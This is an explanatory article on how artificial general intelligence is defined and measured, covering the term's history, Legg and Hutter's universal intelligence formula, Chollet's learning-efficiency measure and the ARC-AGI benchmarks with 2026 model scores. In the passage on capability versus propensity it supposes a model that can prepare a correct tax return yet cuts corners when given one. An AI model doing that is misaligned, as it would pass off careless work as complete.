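# Defining and measuring artificial general intelligence

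## What the term means and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several of the largest AI companies say their goal is to build AGI, but neither they nor outside researchers agree on a definition. Existing definitions measure different things, so the same system can count as AGI under one and fall well short under another.

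A dispute in September 2026 concerned what counts as AGI. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press account reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Neither man named a test that a system has to pass to count as AGI.

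Brockman could cite Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the games and ran the test, treats the result as a major milestone but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the score impressive but not proof of AGI. Like the others, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, did not dispute the score, but he told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*).

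Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes this as a general pattern in which some people defend "it is here" and others "it is decades away" from overlapping evidence. The paper compares three much-cited definitions. One grades how well and how broadly a system performs, another compares its mental abilities with those of an educated adult, and the third measures how efficiently it learns new skills. Aguilera Briones concludes, "These are not three estimates of one quantity". If that is right, better data on Astra would not have ended the argument.

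### History of the term

The idea of AGI predates the term. *agi (disambiguation)*, a jasmi.news essay on the term's history, starts in 1947, when the mathematician Alan Turing described machines that could do any job of a "human computer" (then a person who calculated for a living) in a ten-thousandth of the time. In 1950, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. According to Aguilera Briones, he did this because the concept of thinking is hard to define. Many later definitions of AGI also focus on what a machine can do rather than what it is.

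John McCarthy introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, when the aim was to reproduce human intelligence as a whole. The successes of the following decades were mostly narrow. By about 2000, people were using "AI" for chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Researchers who still pursued the original aim had a poor reputation. Ben Goertzel, one of them, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that anyone who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase".

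In 2001 Goertzel and some other researchers were planning a book and could not agree on a title. They rejected one along the lines of "Real AI", and nobody liked "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, proposed "artificial general intelligence" on their mailing list, partly because the abbreviation was easy to say. The group settled on it in 2002, which probably explains why some histories date the term to that year and others to 2001. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the book, which came out in 2007.

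Mark Gubrud, a physicist, had used the term before them, in a 1997 paper on automated military industry and the dangers of new technology that almost nobody in AI had read. Around 2005 he pointed this out in an online discussion, and the group checked and found he was right. Legg recalled the group's reaction to him as roughly "who are you?", according to 虎嗅网.

The two founding definitions differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, quotes both. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The 2007 book requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied problems in varied settings, and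 the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was built. It does not use human ability as a standard. A machine that could do every office job but learned nothing after it was built would come close to satisfying Gubrud's definition but would fail the book's.

The term then moved from a small research community into companies. Legg co-founded DeepMind, which is now part of Google and published a scheme of AGI levels in 2023. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. But Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, finds "AGI" too religious in tone and prefers "powerful AI", according to jasmi.news. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and suggested in the same interview that it was "sort of" here, Information Age reported.

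### What a definition has to settle

Performance is how well a system does a task, and generality is the breadth of tasks it can handle. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it is narrow and cannot write a letter of complaint. An early chatbot built on a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) was far more general. It would attempt the letter, a recipe, a poem and the multiplication, but do most of them badly. Musser draws this contrast and gives the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that "We got AGI when we started to have language". Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. Their claim is defensible if AGI requires only breadth, but it needs much more evidence if AGI also requires human-level quality across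 that breadth.

A definition may also cover only capability, which is what a system can do when properly set up, or it may include mechanism, which is how the system does it. Burnell and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to capability, listing mental abilities that a general system should have and leaving open what goes on inside. The 2007 book's use of "self-understanding" leans toward including mechanism, as does the use of "AGI" to mean a conscious machine. Even when a definition leaves mechanism out, understanding it can help in judging how a system would handle untested tasks. Marcus says he is less confident about what Astra can and cannot do because he does not know how it works. Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do. A model may be able to prepare a correct tax return and still cut corners when someone gives it one, and Burnell and colleagues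 treat such tendencies as something to measure separately.

Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must be able to do physical work. A system that can diagnose a leak from a photograph and explain the repair perfectly, but has no hands, could meet a definition based on human mental abilities but not one that requires doing the plumber's job. The distinction between mental and physical abilities is not entirely clear, however, since Burnell and colleagues include the production of motor movements in their list of mental faculties.

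It also matters whether the thing being judged is a model or a system. A model is the trained program itself. People use a larger system, which gives the model instructions, tools such as a web browser, and sometimes other models to call on. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, because its parts are increasingly hard to separate and because testing the model alone reveals little about the product people use. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

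Current usage often confuses human-level ability with superhuman ability. Goertzel and the other pioneers expected machines to pass straight through the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point", on the way to superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas observes that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Someone who uses the term that way will reject a claim of AGI even when the speaker meant only human-level ability. A system can also be human-level in one respect and superhuman in another. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, which makes it human-level in what it produces but superhuman in speed.

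### The vocabulary of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, each system plays the same kind of turn-based games, has to work out the rules and the goal for itself, and earns a score that depends on how many moves it needs.

If a model is tested on public questions, its training data may include the answers. A held-out test avoids this by keeping its questions private. ARC Prize's competitions rank entrants on private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, gives 24% as the best competition score on the private set of an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-2.

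A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games and used the median number of moves among those who finished each level as the baseline for that level. In one set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra's score depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize uses two harnesses for official scores. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter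 harness. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the higher figure.

Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so close to the maximum that a benchmark can no longer be used to rank them, just as an easy spelling test cannot rank good spellers. This can happen quickly: *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% in May 2026. Astra's results followed four months later.

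Brockman declared ARC-AGI-3 saturated on the day of Astra's release. Whether it is depends on the harness. Faisal gives the December 2026 figures:

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The two models score nearly the same with the adapter but differ by 20 points under the Standard harness, where a third model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, leads both with 81.2%. So the benchmark still separates models under the Standard harness but has almost stopped doing so with the adapter.

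An AI system is called jagged if it is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. According to jasmi.news, AI systems were discovering new proteins before they could count the letter r in "strawberry". Such a system's average score can be "human-level" even if it doesn't perform like a human on any single task.

### What "human-level" leaves open

Most definitions of AGI compare it with people, but they leave out details that someone must fill in before the comparison can be used to judge a system. Aguilera Briones calls these details hidden parameters. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked much the same questions in Information Age about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans".

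A human baseline depends on who is sampled. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, reasoning that many real tasks draw on schooling. Including adults who left school earlier would probably lower the baseline on many tasks, and sampling only professionals would raise it. A system can beat the median adult on contract law questions and still do worse than nearly any lawyer. ARC Prize did not select its players for skill at puzzles, but its median excludes those who did not complete the level, which probably makes the baseline somewhat harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried.

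Another problem with requiring a system to reach the human median at everything is that it would have to be more evenly capable than the typical person. If ten abilities were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but it is still less than half.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend solely on which tasks are chosen. The standard newspaper definition of AGI leaves unclear whether "cognitive" covers doing one's taxes, writing a poem, negotiating a salary or falling in love, a question raised on jasmi.news. Walsh similarly objects that ARC-AGI-3 covers fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but leaves out much else that people do with their minds.

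Differences in access to tools are easier to overlook. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions and the same access to tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in an experimental harness that let it write and execute code, and Astra built maze solvers and small software libraries for particular games. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the foundation describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools and keeps them separate from its comparison with people.

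Burnell and colleagues note that a system that books the right flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, and they would measure speed alongside ability. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves instead, so its finding that Astra beat the human baseline is about how much trial and error the model needed, not how long it took or how much it cost. The people attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes a game, at about $13 a game before bonuses. OpenAI's model has a setting for how much it reasons before acting. Under the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" setting, in a run that cost about $38,000, to 62.7% at the maximum, in a run that cost about $26,000.

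## Intelligence as success across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without any comparison with people. Legg had given AGI its name, and Marcus Hutter had worked out a theory of an ideal learning machine. They condensed informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned that phrase into a formula that gives any agent a score between 0 and 1, which they call its universal intelligence. The scale has no threshold for AGI, so anyone using it to decide whether a system qualifies has to add one.

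### How the formula works

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pushing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent deals with. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward varies, so the same set-up can represent a chess game, a maze or a job.

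Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. A better agent also keeps track of the results and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

There are infinitely many environments, so the formula cannot count them all equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it. The K of an environment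 is, in effect, the length of the shortest program that simulates it, and every extra bit halves the environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1.

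AIXI, the ideal agent from Hutter's theory, gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

### A worked example

For example, an environment with a K of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with a K of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024.

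| Agent | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.063 |

A scores about twice as high as B, even though B collects more reward in total. Whether this ranking is right depends on the environments. Suppose the simple one has two buttons, one of which always gives a reward. An agent that presses at random gets half the reward, so B has missed one of the simplest possible patterns. Its success in the complex environment therefore looks like a narrow skill. Legg and Hutter want this result for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which they rank below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

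But if the complex environment is running a hospital (which would need far more than 10 bits to describe, and so would weigh far less), most people would call B the more intelligent of the two. The formula is even harder to defend for a third agent that gets 99% of the reward in the simple environment and all of it in the complex one. It scores 0.1247, which is also below A's score, because mastering the complex environment can make up for losing only 1/128, or about 0.8%, of the reward in the simple one.

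### Objections to the premises

The definition is based on the claims that intelligence means achieving goals, that it applies across all environments, and that simpler environments should be given more weight.

Some philosophers reject the claim about goals because they think intelligence depends on how an agent works inside. Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up its replies in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter respond that they don't care how an agent works if it does well in a huge range of environments. For a similar reason, they leave out the resources an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects that developers can make a system more skilled by giving it more data, without making it more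 intelligent. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns, but it loses nothing for the data and computing power used to build it.

Few computable environments resemble ours, which is a problem for a measure that includes all of them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start out knowing a lot about Earth do better here than AIXI does, and that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car. Legg and Hutter do not know how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and they raise the possibility that people would not do much better than some learning algorithms. So it isn't clear where "human-level" falls on the scale.

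As a remedy, Legg and Hutter suggest in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) measuring complexity relative to some knowledge of the world. Describing a kitchen from scratch takes a long program, but a much shorter one will do if the computer already has a description of physics and furniture. But somebody has to choose that knowledge, and if they choose what people know, the score will favour problems that people are good at. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to this kind of circularity, in which people define generality in human terms and then treat humans as the model of it. Educated adults can do a wide range of things, but most can't play chess like a grandmaster.

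Legg and Hutter give simple environments extra weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. IQ tests rely on it too. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They want agents to benefit, on average, from preferring the simplest explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to doubt that appeal is that the razor is a rule for choosing between explanations of one world, which doesn't imply that success in simple worlds deserves more credit. Simplicity is also different from ease, since Legg and Hutter themselves describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum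 reward whatever the agent does.

### The choice of reference machine

K also depends on the reference machine, the computer (in practice, the programming language) that runs the programs. In a language built around lists, programs that handle lists are short, so environments that involve lists get more weight. Switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. That change is negligible for a string of a trillion digits, but weights halve with every added bit of K, so a 7-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 128. If another machine gave the first environment in the example a K of 10 and the second a K of 3, A's score would fall to 0.001 and B's would rise to 0.125, reversing their ranking.

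In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score almost without limit. For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as you like to the maximum. There is also a machine on which AIXI scores almost zero while other agents score almost 1. To construct it, they define an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and the maximum reward forever after any other. They then choose a machine on which this environment carries nearly all the weight. Hutter co-wrote both papers, and the later one calls the measure "entirely subjective".

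Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would pick one for a real test. But a definition that excludes them needs a criterion for natural machines, and Leike and Hutter know of none that works. One proposal was to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another is to admit only machines whose programs can be easily translated to and from those of a standard machine, but then the standard machine still has to be chosen.

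Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. The 2015 proofs don't refute this expectation, because they concern machines chosen to cause problems. Experiments with ordinary machines could support the expectation.

### Attempts to build a test

No one can compute universal intelligence exactly. Finding an environment's K would mean checking every shorter program, and some of those run forever, with no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter compare this to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, even though practical tests can look for only some patterns. This is a fair defence of the definition, but scoring a real system still requires an approximation.

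Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, sampled random programs in BF, a language with only eight symbols, and treated each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without the need to calculate K. They threw out programs that ran too long and ran the rest twice, with the rewards reversed the second time, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. An agent's score was its average reward.

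Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 samples per test. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order they expected. The random agent came last, followed by an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. A runnable approximation of AIXI came first, but it learned slowly and did comparatively worse in shorter runs. The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or the order in which programs gave observations and rewards.

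This is some evidence that an ordinary reference machine produces sensible rankings, but it is limited. Every variation was a small change to one machine, and "sensible" meant agreeing with the testers' expectations about simple algorithms. The sampling also suggests that the two-environment example exaggerates the problem with complex environments, because complex environments far outnumber simple ones, and programs of 20 symbols or more made up a significant share of the total weight.

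Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an "anytime" test for people, animals and machines. The examiner can stop it at any time, and the result becomes more accurate the longer it runs. They had reason not to rely on IQ tests, because in 2003 Dowe and a colleague had written simple programs that got IQ scores similar to a person's, according to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a thesis in Spanish.

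The anytime test starts with very simple environments and adjusts their complexity and speed to the subject's performance, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain in *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013). The score reflects how much complexity and speed the subject can handle, rather than an average over all environments. An agent that was nearly perfect in the simple environment and perfect in the complex one would probably beat agent A on this test.

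In the first trial of a prototype test, people and simple learning algorithms did the same exercises through different interfaces, and the people did not clearly outperform the algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. They suggested several possible reasons, including that it did not adapt to the subject, used patterns that were too simple and left out social behaviour. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments had the kind of random structure that suits algorithms. These explanations are plausible, but the definition does not require people to beat a simple algorithm, so researchers who reject a test because people did badly are relying on a human standard.

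The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) still lists the anytime test among the proposals in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra. The assessment also states that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that every definition of AGI must choose how much each task counts. On this view, the statement "this system is AGI" is incomplete unless it specifies a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and limits on time, computing power and other resources. A system is AGI relative to those choices if it meets nine conditions, including breadth (it does well enough on all but a permitted share of tasks) and robustness (small changes to the tasks rarely make it do much worse).

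Majumdar's basic theorem is that a system can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. For breadth, this follows almost directly from the definition, because a distribution can put all the probability on a task the system does well or on one it fails. The verdict on breadth does not always change, however, since a system that does well enough on every task in the set passes under any distribution. The theorem also does not establish whether some distributions are better than others. Legg and Hutter's weights are a proposal for which one to use, but Majumdar does not discuss them.

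Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from being AGI, which does not follow. If the breadth condition permits failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails none, moving 1% of the probability onto a task it can't do raises its failure rate to 1%, which still passes. Disqualifying this system would take a change larger than 5%, though a smaller one would be enough for a system already close to the limit. The theorem on robustness has a similar gap. Under that theorem, a system is not robust if a change to the tasks makes it do much worse on any share of them, however small, which is correct only if the permitted share is zero.

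Another theorem limits the expected difference between a system's average score on practice tasks and its average score on new tasks from the same distribution. Majumdar presents this standard result as ruling out unlimited generalisation from one set of tasks to another, which the theorem does not address.

The most ambitious claim is that no computer program, including the system itself, can always determine correctly whether a system is AGI. Majumdar bases this on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do). The theorem's proof relies on the fact that some programs run forever. Majumdar's agents, however, have limited time and computing power, so an examiner can run one on a task and see what happens. If the list of tasks is finite, the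 examiner can test the agent on all of them. If it is infinite, a random sample gives an estimate of the failure rate. Perfect certification may still be impossible for an infinite list, but Rice's theorem does not prove that it is.

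## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet's own definition of intelligence starts from his objection to Legg and Hutter's formula, that developers can give a system skill by supplying data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and it introduced the first ARC puzzles as a test of this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded in 2024, builds on this definition by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

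### Why skill proves little

People treat chess skill as a sign of intelligence because a strong player must have learned the game, using abilities that also help with other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because their developers can write their own understanding of a task into the program, or supply so much training data that it includes something close to every situation the system will face. With enough of either, a system can become very good at a task while having almost no ability to deal with anything new. For example, a program that looks up the best move in a complete table of noughts-and-crosses positions never loses, but it can't play on a slightly larger board.

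Chollet's measure therefore sets what a system achieves against the knowledge and practice it needed to get there. It uses three quantities:

- Priors are what the system knows about a task before it practises. Chollet expresses them as the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contains.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice. Irrelevant data does not count, but a lesson that the system fails to absorb counts again when it comes up again.
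- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that practice does not supply. It is zero if the simplest way of handling the practice cases also works in the test.

Without some technical details, a system's intelligence is the average, over a stated set of tasks, of

(value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Suppose two people learn a new card game and become equally good at it, one after 20 games and the other after 500. Both started with a fifth of what they needed to know, so their priors are 0.2. Value and skill count as 1, and generalisation difficulty as 0.5. If the quick learner's experience is 0.2, they score 0.5/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1.25. If the slow learner's is 0.8, they score 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A program that plays just as well because its author built in 90% of the strategy, and that needed only 0.1 of experience, also scores 0.5/(0.9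 + 0.1) = 0.5. In Chollet's full version, the slow learner would score even lower, because after 500 games less of the test would be new to them, which lowers the generalisation difficulty.

Like universal intelligence, this measure relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly and its values depend on the reference machine. But Legg and Hutter included every computable environment, while Chollet requires a stated set of tasks. For human-like intelligence, he chooses tasks that people can do. His formula leaves out computing power, energy and time.

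In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. Two examples support this doubt. A doctor who could no longer learn anything new would do badly on Chollet's measure but might still make excellent diagnoses. An AI system that could do every existing office job, but needed a million examples to learn a new one, would also score low, yet employers might not care until the jobs changed. Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting how a system will handle work that nobody prepared it for.

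### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Nobody can measure how much a model trained on a large part of the internet already knows about a given task. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that most of that knowledge would be useless. They require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as simple counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, which children typically have before the age of four. Each puzzle also has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits the solver's experience with that rule.

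In ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, each example is a pair of coloured grids, and an unstated rule, such as objects falling to the bottom, turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has to produce its partner, which can be as large as 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and *ARC Prize 2025* gives the current number as two. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved. In the original human check, only two people tried the private puzzles, and they scored 97% and 98%.

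Some of these puzzles turned out not to need much reasoning. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entrants in a 2020 competition together solved 49% of the private set, mostly by having computers try huge numbers of candidate programs. Organisers also used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and gave out about 10,000 scores on them, each of which could help entrants tune their systems to those puzzles.

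ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle or makes each step depend on the one before. The ARC Prize Foundation tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, and each puzzle in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two of them. ARC Prize describes such puzzles as 100% solvable by humans. That is true of the group as a whole, but Chollet and colleagues report that participants solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted.

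Neither version measures efficiency directly, because a correct answer earns the same credit however much computing power it took. This mattered in December 2024, when the foundation tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI-1. It used the semi-private set, which the foundation does not publish but has to send to companies' servers during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results, with costs that the foundation later re-estimated:

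| o3 setting | Score | Total cost | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 75.7% | $2,680 | $26 |
| About 172 times as much compute | 87.5% | $456,000 | $4,560 |

Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, so it had already seen the format. Chollet considered the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks but did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released publicly scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting, and only 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

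### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The games test four abilities.

One public game requires all four. The player has to reproduce a small target picture using a container of paint. Exploration means pressing keys and finding that one rotates the container and another dips it. Modelling means working out that the container's position determines where the paint goes. Goal-setting means realising that the picture in the corner is the target. Planning and execution means putting the rotations and dips in the right order, and changing the plan if something unexpected happens. In spring 2026, ARC Prize found that Anthropic's Claude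 Opus 4.7 discovered what both keys did within six moves but never combined the two actions into a plan, and scored zero.

The foundation recruited 486 people to try 414 candidate games, with ten people on each. It considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

For each level a model completes, the scoring rule divides the human baseline by the number of moves the model made, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 40 gets about 6%. The rule caps the ratio at 1.15 so one lucky shortcut can't make up for poor play elsewhere. Official runs stop a model at five times the baseline.

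Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that finishes the first three levels in twice the median human number of moves, then gets stuck, earns a quarter of the credit for each finished level and scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25/15, or 10%. The overall score is the average across games. A typical person would score well below 100% under this rule, since unfinished levels earn nothing and about half of those who finish a level need more moves than the median.

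Version 3 comes closer than the earlier puzzles to Chollet's definition because each move is a piece of experience. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the number of moves as a proxy for data, time, computing power and risk. The number of moves is a reasonable proxy for data and risk but a poor one for computing power, because a model can reason for an hour between two moves without losing credit.

### Scores and costs in 2026

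At the launch of version 3, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. In July the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* pointed out that, if the trend continued, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in September, at least with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *Results* and the launch paper give these scores:

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
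|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% (62.7% with the Standard harness) |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The foundation's list does not include the harness used for the November scores. The scores for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra must come from the Provider Adapter, since both models score far lower with the Standard harness.

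Smaller models still scored near the bottom on version 3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on version 1 and 81.7% on version 2, but only 2.6% on version 3. The foundation built all three versions to measure how well a system deals with novelty, so either the games in version 3 require abilities that the puzzles in the first two versions don't, or the puzzle scores exaggerate what the smaller models can do.

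In one run with the Provider Adapter, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline on the levels it completed. ARC Prize found that once a leading model learns how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. Models that use brute force still need many more moves.

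Astra was roughly 27 times as expensive as a human per game. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while a human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. The foundation's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's published runs cost more. Astra therefore meets the standard of learning "as efficiently as a human" on these games if efficiency is measured in moves, but not if it is measured in money. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost because the foundation regards using few resources as part of intelligence, but cost does not affect the score.

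### The harness dispute

At launch the foundation refused to use special harnesses for official scores. Models received a short prompt telling them to win the game, and they could carry only their written reply from one move to the next. *ARC-AGI-3* justifies the refusal with an experiment. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using a few public games, and the foundation then tested it on other games. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that such a harness mostly reflects its designers' knowledge of particular games.

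OpenAI objected to how the official set-up handled memory. OpenAI's models reason in hidden text before they act, and the set-up discarded that text after every move. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

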